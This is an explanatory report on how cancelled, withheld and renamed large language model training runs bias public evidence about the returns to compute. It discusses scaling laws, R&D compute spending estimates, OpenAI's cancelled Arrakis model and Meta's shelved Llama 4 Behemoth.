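# Abandoned, unreleased and renamed AI training runs, and how they bias public evidence on scaling

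## Why evidence on AI scaling comes from released models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, tend to improve when their developers train them with more computing power. Outsiders estimate how much they improve mostly by comparing models that companies chose to release. But companies also cancel some training runs, keep some finished models to themselves, and sell some models under different names than planned. Few of these cases produce public measurements. The missing results can make scaling look better or worse than it is, depending on which runs are missing and what one wants to know.

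### Training runs and compute

A training run is one continuous effort to train a model, ending in completion or cancellation. The model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on its Llama 3 family, describes the usual two stages. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to gradually improve its predictions. In post-training, the developer trains the network further, through reinforcement learning or other methods, so that it follows instructions and improves at tasks such as coding.

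Compute is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For language models a rule of thumb gives a good estimate:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research organisation that tracks AI development, explains why training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Running a token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same number Meta reports.

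When a developer discloses neither figure, outsiders can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the fraction of that speed they reached, which is typically 30–50% for large runs. Both methods usually count only the final version of a system and leave out the compute used on earlier attempts.

### What a scaling law is

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, its data or its compute. The error is usually the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

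L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the lowest loss any model could reach, since text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the loss added by having a finite model and finite data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the fit, gives the original values as E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, α = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and β = 0.2849.

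Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of about 1.92 for this model. They also concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute split that way, the predicted loss falls to about 1.85, and another factor of ten lowers it to about 1.81. Each tenfold increase removes roughly 30% of the remaining error above the floor, so the absolute gains shrink but never reach zero.

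The decimals in the formula's fitted values are unreliable. *Chinchilla Scaling* re-fitted the formula on 240 data points and got values that differ from the original ones by far more than chance would explain. Even N is ambiguous. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) lists one of the models at 1,266 million parameters as originally reported and at 1,073 million by the standard formula. A bigger limitation is that the formula predicts loss, while most people care about the return to scale, meaning the gain in capability from a given multiplication of compute, usually tenfold. Estimating that gain requires converting predicted loss into scores on benchmarks (standard tests), which introduces further errors.

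### Controlled series and comparisons across companies

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their scaling law to more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. In a controlled series like this, one team trains many models with one recipe, varies only size and data, and knows about every run, including those that came out badly. The team may still publish selectively. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that only 17 provided metric scores or model checkpoints. But the team itself has the full set of runs and can fit its law to all of them.

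Hoffmann and colleagues remark that developers can typically afford to train their largest models only once, and nobody can fit a scaling curve to a single run. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 13 involved models above 2 billion parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives Chinchilla's ratio as about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, training a 2-billion-parameter model takes around 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1/80,000 of the compute Meta used for its 405-billion-parameter model. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how far beyond its data a scaling law stays accurate.

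Meta's researchers trained small models with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP, extrapolated to almost four thousand times more compute, and slightly underestimated their large model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. This is good evidence that scaling can be predictable over a large range of compute. But Meta published the forecast alongside a model it was proud of. If the forecast had missed badly and Meta had shelved the model, it would probably not have disclosed the miss.

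Claims about the largest scales therefore rest mainly on comparisons across the released models of different companies. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) assembled 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning. They estimated the effect of compute, controlling for release period and developer. Ten times the compute raised the log-odds of the score by 0.79, which would lift a score of 50% to about 69%. Among major developers, the estimate was 1.10 for the half of the models with less compute and 0.47 for the half with more. With 61 models in each half, it is hard to tell whether the difference is a real decline in the return to scale or an artefact of which large models companies released.

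Released models are hard to compare because their training recipes differ enormously. Chinchilla beat Gopher, an earlier model four times its size, with the same compute budget. Mertens and colleagues found that, within a single company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as compute-efficient as those at the 10th. That gap is larger than the tenfold increase in compute whose effect they wanted to measure. Averaging over many models helps, but the sample is smaller than it looks because many leaderboard entries are modified versions of the same base model. In the team's data, 770 entries came from just 211 base models. The team also relied on outside estimates of size and data for the 16 large closed models. When it excluded them, compute was still the main driver of progress at the frontier.

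Compute also rose over the same years that algorithms improved, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to avoid this problem by comparing models only within families that shared a recipe. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta, with four models each.

### From a run to a data point

If a company starts a training run ten times larger than its last one, the run can't appear on anyone's scaling chart until the company finishes it. The company may abandon the run because the early results are disappointing or because it wants the chips for something else.

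Next the company has to release the model, or at least describe it in public. Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI models, and its documentation, *Records*, lists "Unreleased" as a category of public access. A model that nobody outside the company can use may still get an entry if its developer writes about it. But developers have less reason to write about a model they have dropped.

Someone then has to work out the compute, and many models drop out at this stage. Only 1,429 of the 3,731 models in the database (38%) have a compute figure. Epoch AI's *Estimation* sorts these figures by reliability: "Confident" entries should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, "Likely" ones within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" ones within a factor of about 31. A tenfold error in compute is as large as the increase in compute whose effect one is trying to measure.

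Some of the best-known models have a worse problem, because their compute figures were inferred from their benchmark scores. *Compute-intensive models*, a snapshot of Epoch AI's entries from early 2025, gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4o and a similar figure for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI based both estimates on how much compute other models had needed to score as well. Using these figures to measure how scores rise with compute would be circular, and Epoch AI tells users to exclude them from such analyses. So a company can release a model that is widely tested without adding to the evidence on the return to scale.

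The last filter is inclusion in the database. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* requires reliable documentation that the model exists and matters to machine learning, a component that learns, and actual training rather than a theoretical description. Epoch AI then marks a model as notable if it meets any of these criteria:

- over 5,000 citations (the overview page, Epoch AI's *AI Models*, gives 1,000);
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater;
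- over one million monthly users;
- state-of-the-art performance, typically on a recognised benchmark;
- historical significance on a par with the above.

Epoch AI staff can also add models at their discretion. The criteria based on citations, users and benchmark records favor successful models, but the cost criterion does not, so an expensive failure would count as notable if someone documented it reliably. Failures are missing mostly because nobody announces them, and Epoch AI finds its entries through papers, news coverage, company releases and a weekly automated search for newly released models.

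When a model family contains several sizes, Epoch AI's rules also favor the version with the most compute. This suits tracking the frontier, but it can leave out the smaller models needed to compare sizes trained with the same recipe. The notability test can also exclude controlled studies of scaling. Epoch AI's own example of a paper that fails the test is such a study, on board games.

### Survivorship bias

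A selection effect is a distortion that arises when the thing under study influences which cases an observer sees. Survivorship bias is the selection effect that arises when only the successes remain visible. In the classic case, from the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald studied the damage on American aircraft that had returned from combat. His analysis implied that armour should go where the returning planes had few holes. If enemy fire hits all parts of a plane about equally, those are the parts where a hit brings a plane down.

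A training run that goes badly may never lead to a released model, just as some military planes never returned to their airfield. The comparison is imperfect in two ways. The military knew how many planes it had sent out, but nobody outside the AI companies knows how many large runs have begun. Also, a plane that failed to return had almost always been lost, whereas an unreleased model may be excellent but, in its developer's view, too dangerous or too costly to offer. When such models are missing, the public record understates how well training runs have gone.

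### Three questions about scaling

People who argue about missing runs are often answering different questions.

The gain from scale can mean the improvement from ten times the compute when training works, or the average improvement across all attempted runs, including failures. Suppose ten companies each try a tenfold larger run. Seven gain 10 points on some test and release their models, while three gain nothing and shelve theirs. The public sees a gain of 10 points, but the average gain across all ten runs is 7.

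Whether 10 is also the wrong figure for competent training depends on why the three runs failed. If a software bug ruined them, 10 is right, because those runs were not a test of what scale can do. If the three companies did everything properly and the extra compute did not help, the figure for competent training is also 7, and the released models overstate it. Hidden failures always matter to someone budgeting for the next attempt, but someone asking whether scaling works needs to know why runs failed as much as how many did. The press reports of late 2024 that scaling had stalled were about particular disappointing runs, so they bear most directly on the average attempt.

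Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of compute. This roughly measures what scale achieves when training works, and adding a few failed models would barely change it. Adding missing strong models would change it more, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the true boundary could be higher if an underrepresented family of models does consistently better. The regression by Mertens and colleagues describes the average released model, which is easy to mistake for the average training run.

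Ho and colleagues estimate that the best public models improve by 0.55 units a year on their capability scale, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Hidden runs can't make that figure wrong as a description of public models, but the figure alone is weak evidence about scale, because better algorithms also raise the trend. The same team roughly estimates that better algorithms would add about 0.3 units a year even with compute held fixed, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5. Release decisions affect the trend too. If a company holds back its best model for a year, the public trend slows even though the return to scale hasn't changed.

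## How much training never appears in a released model

Most of the compute that AI companies pay for in research and development (R&D) does not go into the models they release. At OpenAI in 2024, released models accounted for about a tenth of this compute. Most of the rest probably went to ordinary experiments, but it was enough compute that it could have included several undisclosed training runs as large as OpenAI's largest.

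### Final, exploratory and full-scale runs

A final run covers the pretraining and post-training that produced a model the company released. An exploratory run tests an idea or prepares for a larger run, and the company never intends to release the resulting model. For example, a developer might test a new data source by training two small models, one with the new data and one without, and comparing them.

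A failed run is one that did not serve the purpose its developer started it for, for example because a bug ruined it, or because the company meant to release the model and found it disappointing. Whether a run failed therefore depends on its purpose as well as on how good the model was. An exploratory run that shows an idea to be useless is a success. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes software progress as trying ideas and seeing which work, with R&D compute used to run the tests. Similarly, the roughly 400 models that Hoffmann and colleagues used to fit their scaling law served their purpose, so they don't count as failed attempts at Chinchilla.

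A full-scale run is about as large as the developer's biggest final runs of the time. The argument that hidden failures make scaling look better than it is applies mainly to these runs, because the public evidence at the largest scales comes from so few models. A full-scale run can stay hidden without having failed, and final runs can also fall short of expectations. GPT-4.5 counts as a final run, although OpenAI had reportedly hoped to call it GPT-5.

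The words "of the time" matter because computing capacity grows fast. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew about 17-fold in two years, to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s (a standard Nvidia AI chip) at the end of 2025. A company with 1 million H100s could do dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once, so a run that was full-scale in 2022 could be a routine experiment now.

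### Epoch AI's estimates for three companies

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what three companies spent on R&D compute with what their final runs probably cost. R&D compute includes final runs, experiments, synthetic data generation and the training of unreleased models, but not inference (running finished models for customers).

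| Company | Spending period | Releases counted | R&D compute | Final runs (share) | Final runs (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January–December 2024 | April 2024–March 2025 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024–September 2025 | January–December 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024–June 2025 | October 2024–September 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

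The Chinese AI companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. OpenAI had published nothing comparable, so Epoch AI relied on press reports about documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024. According to these reports, OpenAI's training compute for 2024 cost $3 billion, including a projection for the last quarter. The documents also listed $1 billion of research compute, amortised over "multiple years", which means that OpenAI counted only part of the cost in 2024. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion and the R&D total $5 billion. Final runs remain a small share of the total under other assumptions. With a three-year schedule, the total would be $6 billion and the share of final runs 8%. If the $1 billion was the whole research cost, the share would be 12%.

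Companies pay for training some months before they release the model, so Denain and Wu compared spending in each period with the models released about one quarter later. For OpenAI, these were mainly GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, a preview of the reasoning model o3, and the video generator Sora Turbo.

For most models Epoch AI had an estimate of training compute but not of cost. Denain and Wu converted one into the other with this formula:

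cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu assumed Nvidia's H800 chip, which can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. They also assumed that pretraining reaches 15–35% of that speed (the utilisation) and that renting a chip costs $1.50–$3 an hour. With values from the middle of those ranges, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 1.2 million chip-hours and costs $2.6 million. The cost falls to $1.2 million with the highest utilisation and lowest rental price, and rises to $5.6 million with the lowest utilisation and highest rental price.

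Reinforcement learning uses the chips less efficiently because the model spends much of its time generating text. Denain and Wu's main text gives a utilisation of 5–20% for this stage, while their appendix gives 1–10%. If the lower range is correct, final runs would cost more and make up a larger share of spending.

To test how much these uncertainties matter, Denain and Wu recalculated the costs 50,000 times with randomly drawn inputs. In each draw they used the same price and utilisation rate for all of a company's models, reasoning that both depend mostly on the market and the period. Errors in these inputs therefore don't average out across models. Together they make a company's share uncertain by a factor of about two in either direction, so Z.ai's 12.3% could easily be 6% or 25%.

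MiniMax's figure depends heavily on its video generator, Hailuo. Denain and Wu estimate that Hailuo 02 cost $18 million to train (90% interval: $5 million to $51 million). They describe this as about 40% of MiniMax's training total, though it is more than half of the $32 million implied by the 22.6% share. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2% (6.4% to 23.5%). That is too low for the rest of the company, because it removes Hailuo from the final runs but leaves its experiments in the R&D total. Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue, and if it also used a third of the R&D compute, the share for everything else would be about 18%. If Hailuo 02 cost $51 million, the top of its interval, final runs would take up nearly half of MiniMax's R&D compute, about 46%.

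These are shares of spending, which understate the final runs' share of FLOP because experiments waste more chip time on failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If OpenAI's other R&D work was half as efficient as its final runs, those runs accounted for about 18% of the FLOP but 9.6% of the spending. Z.ai's disclosed spending covers computing services bought from other companies but not its own hardware, so its true R&D total is probably somewhat larger and the share spent on final runs smaller.

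Three companies are too few to show why the shares differ. Companies behind the frontier may be able to skip some experiments by learning from the leaders, and so spend more of their budget on final runs. MiniMax fits this explanation. Anthropic has accused it of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. But Z.ai is also behind the frontier, and its share is close to OpenAI's. Still, a low share for final runs is not necessarily a sign of failure, because a company at the frontier has more to find out for itself and would spend heavily on experiments even if every large run went well.

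### How many full-scale runs could OpenAI have hidden?

In 2024, OpenAI spent roughly $4.5 billion on R&D compute outside its final training runs. Dividing that by the cost of one full-scale run gives the number of such runs it could have paid for.

GPT-4.5 is the natural yardstick, since it probably accounts for most of the $480 million that OpenAI spent on final runs. Epoch AI had better evidence about the cluster that trained it than about its FLOP, and therefore estimated the cost directly from three ranges:

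- 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips;
- 90 to 165 days of training;
- $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

The midpoints (geometric means, which suit ranges this wide) are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12 per chip-hour, which give a cost of about $390 million. The remaining $4.5 billion would have paid for at most 11 or 12 runs of this size. If the errors in the three inputs are independent, GPT-4.5 probably cost between $200 million and $750 million, so the maximum could be anywhere from 6 to 22 runs.

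Counting chips instead of dollars gives a lower ceiling. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later. If it grew at a steady rate, OpenAI had about 1.9 billion chip-hours in 2024. About three quarters of its compute spending went to R&D, which suggests R&D got 1.4 billion chip-hours. GPT-4.5 took about 185 million at the midpoints. Subtracting the final runs leaves enough for about six more runs of that size. The two methods disagree because OpenAI's total compute bill works out to more than $3.50 per chip-hour, far above the $2.12 used for GPT-4.5. Either the bill covered more than chip rental or GPT-4.5 cost more than $390 million.

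Six and twelve are upper limits on how many full-scale runs OpenAI could have completed and hidden. Both assume that, outside its final runs, OpenAI did no small experiments, generated no synthetic data and left no chips idle. Nobody develops models this way, so the true number must be well below these limits, and it could be zero. OpenAI could have started more large runs than it could have finished, though, because a run cancelled a quarter of the way through would have used only about a quarter of the compute.

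The ceiling rules out dozens of completed full-scale failures in a single year. That is only mildly reassuring, because OpenAI's list of final runs for the period contains just one known to be on GPT-4.5's scale. If two more runs of that size had disappointed and gone unreleased, the public would have seen one result out of three, and the spending figures would look the same.

Some of the $4.5 billion probably went to models that OpenAI released later. Epoch AI stopped counting releases at the end of March 2025, so anything OpenAI spent in 2024 on GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, counts as spending outside final runs. Denain and Wu list "never released" models as one use of R&D compute, but the 2024 figure doesn't separate these from unfinished models, and outsiders don't know which models OpenAI intended to release. There is also an error in the opposite direction. OpenAI released GPT-4o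 in May 2024 and may have paid for part of its training in 2023, yet Epoch AI compared the whole cost with the 2024 budget. Because OpenAI's spending was rising quickly, the amount spent on future models is probably the larger of the two. That probably leaves less than $4.5 billion for abandoned runs, which somewhat weakens the case that many failures are hidden.

### What the 2026 stock-market filings add

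Denain and Wu hoped that stock-market listings by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would provide better data. Estimating the share of R&D compute used for final runs requires a company's total R&D compute and the cost of its final runs. Learning about failures also requires knowing what happened to the other large runs. The figures reported so far help mostly with total R&D compute.

SpaceX's *S-1* (2026), the registration document for its share sale, divides the company's business into space, connectivity and AI. SpaceX owns xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*, the AI segment lost $6.4 billion in 2025 and accounted for $7.72 billion of capital expenditure in the first quarter of 2026. Capital expenditure is what a company pays for equipment, which it can use for years and for any purpose. These totals don't show how much xAI spent on research compute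 or how its large runs turned out.

OpenAI filed its own registration document confidentially on June 8, according to PitchBook (2026), and by late October Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expected the listing in 2027. The best figures for its later spending are therefore still outside estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $8 billion on R&D compute in 2025, half of its compute spending that year. This updates the $5 billion total for 2024 but not the 9.6% figure.

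Anthropic's October 26 filing provides more useful figures. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company spent this amount in the first half of the year. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of the money went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers. Anthropic therefore spent at least $4.5 billion on R&D compute in six months, more than the $4.1 billion that Epoch AI attributes to it for all of 2025. However, the R&D figure combines final, exploratory and abandoned runs.

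Anthropic's chief science officer said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). At Denain and Wu's middling price and utilisation, a final run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $260 million, or 6% of the $4.5 billion Anthropic spent on R&D compute in half a year. Even five such releases in that time would account for less than a third of the spending. This fits the pattern at the other three companies, but it is a rough check. A few of the models may have been much larger, and a run with a lot of reinforcement learning would cost more per FLOP, while Anthropic's chips may be cheaper than the ones Denain and Wu assumed.

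Separately from the filing, Anthropic published a breakdown of its R&D compute for the week of July 13–20. It attributed about 6% to safety work and about 12% to research driven by AI, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). These categories describe the kind of work, so an abandoned run could fall into the same category as a successful one. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the post that introduced these metrics, also says the company plans to give outside evaluators access to internal data comparable to what its risk assessment teams have. Evaluators with that access could count the large runs directly, including those Anthropic cancelled.

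## Large runs that were abandoned

Outside evaluators have not yet published a count of cancelled runs, so the public learns of them only through company announcements and leaks. Two large cases have become public this way. OpenAI scrapped a model called Arrakis by mid-2023, and Meta reportedly dropped Llama 4 Behemoth in August 2025. Both models disappointed their developers, but they provide little evidence about what ten times the compute can do. OpenAI designed Arrakis to be cheaper to run than GPT-4 rather than more capable, and Behemoth probably used only about 1.4 times as much compute as Meta's largest earlier model.

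### What counts as abandoned

An abandoned run is one whose developer meant to release the model, but stopped training partway or shelved the finished model because it disappointed. A run with no planned release is exploratory, however badly it went. If the model worked as hoped but the developer kept it back for safety, cost or internal use, it is a withheld model.

A capable model that is too expensive to offer can be hard to classify as abandoned or withheld. This report counts it as withheld if its developer expected the expense. If the developer built it to save money, as with Arrakis, it counts as abandoned because it didn't achieve its purpose.

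A delayed run is one that the developer still intends to release, but it often can't be distinguished from an abandoned one until later. Meta's main project after Llama 4 looked doubtful for months. CNBC's *From Llamas to Avocados* (2025) reported that many employees had expected a model codenamed Avocado by the end of 2025, but that the plan had slipped to the first quarter of 2026. Meta replied that the timing of its training had not meaningfully changed. Peers's *Meta Tries to Light a Fire in AI Market* recounts a March 2026 New York Times report that Meta had put off its new models because they fell short of rivals. A month later Meta released Muse Spark, which was almost certainly the same model. A list of failures compiled in March could easily have included it.

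A run is not abandoned if its developer releases it under a different name, as OpenAI did when it released Orion as GPT-4.5. Claude 3.5 Opus, which Anthropic announced but never released, is harder to classify.

### How good the evidence is

Evidence about an abandoned run can come from the company, named individuals, anonymous sources in news reports, or outsiders' inferences. These are listed roughly from most to least reliable, but the order depends on the claim. A company is the best source on its model's size, but it chooses which benchmark results to publish, so it is a poor source on the model's quality. Anonymous employees may know about failures that the company would never announce.

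Leakers may also want to influence the outcome. When newspapers reported in July 2025 that Meta's leaders were arguing over Behemoth's future, Siegler suggested in *Open Source AI was the Path Forward* that some factions might be using leaks to pressure the company.

The number of articles is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. Most coverage of Behemoth's troubles repeats one Wall Street Journal report from May 2025 or two New York Times reports from July and August. But Siegler mentions that The Information, a technology news site, backed up the July report, so at least three newsrooms had sources of some kind, compared with only one for Arrakis.

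### OpenAI's Arrakis

OpenAI never announced Arrakis, a model it had cancelled months before Jon Victor and Aaron Holmes reported on it at The Information in October 2023, citing people with knowledge of the situation. By their account, OpenAI's engineers began work in late 2022, around the time ChatGPT became hugely popular. The company had already finished GPT-4 and wanted a model that would make the chatbot cheaper to run. A quick success would also have shown Microsoft how fast OpenAI could produce new models while the two companies were finalising a $10 billion deal. Meyer (2023) writes in *OpenAI’s winning streak falters with reported failure of ‘Arrakis’ project* that the failure reportedly disappointed some Microsoft executives.

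The savings were supposed to come from a sparse design. An ordinary, dense model uses all its parameters to process each token, while a sparse model uses only some of them. In the common version, called a mixture of experts, the network contains many alternative blocks, or experts, and a small routing component sends each token to one or a few of them. For example, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes a model called Maverick that has 400 billion parameters but activates only 17 billion per token, so it needs about 1/24 as much arithmetic as a dense model of the same size. The saving in money is smaller, because the chips still have to hold all 400 billion parameters in memory.

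OpenAI started training Arrakis in spring 2023, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly canceled "Arrakis", its more efficient GPT-4 level AI model*, a summary of The Information's report. The team soon realised the model was not performing well enough and spent a month trying to fix it before OpenAI's leaders ended the project. The model's sparse design had worked in early tests, and the sources could not explain why it failed in the larger model.

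The Information reported that OpenAI cancelled Arrakis because it ran less efficiently than the company had expected, while The Decoder attributed the cancellation to the model's quality. Both could be right, because designers can usually trade quality for efficiency. Activating more parameters per token tends to improve a sparse model's answers but also makes them more expensive. If Arrakis could match GPT-4 only at close to GPT-4's running cost, it was either too weak or too expensive, depending on how many parameters it activated.

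The Decoder also repeats claims from FeltSteam, a pseudonymous leaker who had described Arrakis before the news report. FeltSteam thought Arrakis might be a system for producing efficient models rather than a single model, in which case it would not be one training run. These claims deserve much less weight than The Information's account, since its reporters at least knew who their sources were.

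Arrakis is weak evidence about the returns to scale. OpenAI wanted it to match GPT-4 at a lower price, and its failure to do so doesn't show what ten times GPT-4's compute would achieve. OpenAI has also never published the model's size or training compute, so nobody could place it on a scaling chart even with a benchmark score.

Arrakis is better evidence about how well small runs predict large ones. Meta published its successful forecast for Llama 3, whereas the company behind Arrakis appears to have published nothing after the small tests looked good and the large run disappointed. If there are many such cases, the public record makes scaling look more predictable than it is, at least when a developer changes the design and the size together.

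The only evidence for this is what two anonymous people told one newsroom, with no loss curves or benchmark scores. Sparse designs do work in large models. Meta later used one for the whole Llama 4 family and reported that it gave better quality than a dense design for the same amount of training compute. The problem in 2023 was therefore probably OpenAI's particular design or how the team trained it.

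### Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta announced Behemoth on April 5, 2025, the day it released two smaller models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. Behemoth was a mixture of experts with nearly 2 trillion parameters, 288 billion of them active for each token. Meta claimed that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several mathematics and science benchmarks, including MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond. Nobody outside the company could check this claim because the model was still training.

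Meta never released Behemoth, but had already used it as a teacher for Maverick, which it did release. In ordinary pretraining, a model learns from the token that comes next in the text. Maverick also learned from the probabilities that Behemoth assigned to every possible next token, which carry more information. Meta varied the weight of the two signals during training. It called the method codistillation because Behemoth produced most of these probabilities while processing the same text for its own training, which saved Meta from running the huge model a second time. In its summary, Meta credits distillation for the quality of both released models, but in its technical description it mentions only Maverick.

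Meta did not disclose Behemoth's training compute, but a rough estimate is possible using the usual rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per active parameter per training token. Behemoth had 288 billion active parameters, and Meta's data mixture for Llama 4 contained more than 30 trillion tokens. If Behemoth trained on 30 trillion, it took 6 × 288 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta used 32,000 chips, each running at 390 trillion operations per second, so pretraining would have taken about seven weeks without interruptions, or 37 million chip-hours. Behemoth was a full-scale run by Meta's standards, though GPT-4.5 probably took about five times as many chip-hours.

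Within six weeks, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's internal target for the release had moved from April to June and then to "fall or later" (copy in Dow Jones, *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model*, 2025). Engineers were struggling to improve the model significantly. Some employees doubted that it was enough of an advance on earlier versions to justify a release, and some worried that it would not live up to Meta's public claims. Senior executives blamed the team that had built Llama 4. The Journal's sources for all of this were unnamed, and Meta declined to comment. Meta had never publicly committed to a date, so the deadlines it missed were internal (Nusca, *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, 2025).

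The employees' doubts and Meta's benchmark claims could both be accurate, because a model could beat GPT-4.5 on MATH-500 and still look outdated a few months later. Meta compared Behemoth with models that answer more or less directly, but by spring 2025 its competitors were turning to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and do much better on mathematics. Meta seemed to have missed this shift, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Behemoth AI model delay signals struggles to match new paradigms*.

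There is also reason to discount Meta's own results. The company had submitted a specially tuned model to a popular chatbot leaderboard, where it scored better than the version Meta released. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later acknowledged this.

In June 2025, Meta spent $14.3 billion on a deal that brought in Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, and a few of his colleagues. Wang became chief AI officer and a leader of a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. In July the New York Times reported, citing two people, that Wang and other leaders of the group had discussed abandoning Behemoth in favour of a closed model, one that outsiders can't download. BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*, a reprint of TechCrunch's account, adds that the newspaper's sources said Meta had finished training Behemoth but delayed its release because of weak internal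 results. Testing reportedly stopped when the new group started work.

The New York Times reported on August 19 that Wang's team had abandoned Behemoth and was developing a new model from scratch, according to Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Plans To Shake Up Meta's AI Efforts, Again* (2025). Capital Brief's *Meta splits AI division into four new groups in latest restructuring* says the team abandoned Behemoth because of disappointing tests.

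Disappointment with Behemoth explains Meta's decision better than its move away from open models does, though the July report is consistent with either. Meta could have offered Behemoth as a closed model, but it started a new one instead. If Meta did shelve a good model because it was moving away from open models, Behemoth was withheld rather than abandoned.

Cost and office politics may have contributed as well. Behemoth activates 17 times as many parameters as Maverick, so it needs about 17 times as much arithmetic to produce an answer of the same length. That raises the release bar, the capability a model must reach, given its cost, for its developer to release it. Wang's team also had little reason to favor a model it had inherited from the people it was replacing.

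As of December 2026, Meta has not released Behemoth. It doesn't seem to have announced a cancellation, so the claim that it dropped the model rests on anonymous sources, though twenty months without a release make that claim very credible. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, did discuss the wider failure of Llama 4 on the record, in an interview with Kantrowitz (2026), *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*. He argued that the era of big monolithic models is over, but he was also promoting Meta's new strategy.

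Muse Spark used code and datasets associated with Llama 4, *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the project. Wang's suggestion that his team had built Muse Spark from scratch irritated some of their colleagues.

### Whether Behemoth shows that scaling failed

Behemoth's training compute, an estimated 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, was only about 1.4 times that of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Much of Behemoth's reputation as a failure of scale comes from its 2 trillion parameters. Based on the average effect that Mertens and colleagues found, this extra compute would raise a benchmark score of 50% to about 53%. If Behemoth trained on twice as many tokens as assumed here, the score would rise to about 59%. Meta must have been counting on its new design and data for most of the improvement.

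Later events also suggest that the recipe was at fault. SemiAnalysis, an outside research firm, inferred that several technical choices were to blame, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Meta Plans to Abandon Llama 4 Behemoth. But Why?*. When Meta released Muse Spark, it claimed its rebuilt methods could match Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute, as Fortune (2026) reported. By October, Meta's newer Muse models had reached the frontier, according to Forlini (2026), in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*. The tenfold figure comes from Meta, which had an incentive to make the new team look good. But even if the true factor is three, the old recipe's weakness would outweigh the benefit of 1.4 times more compute.

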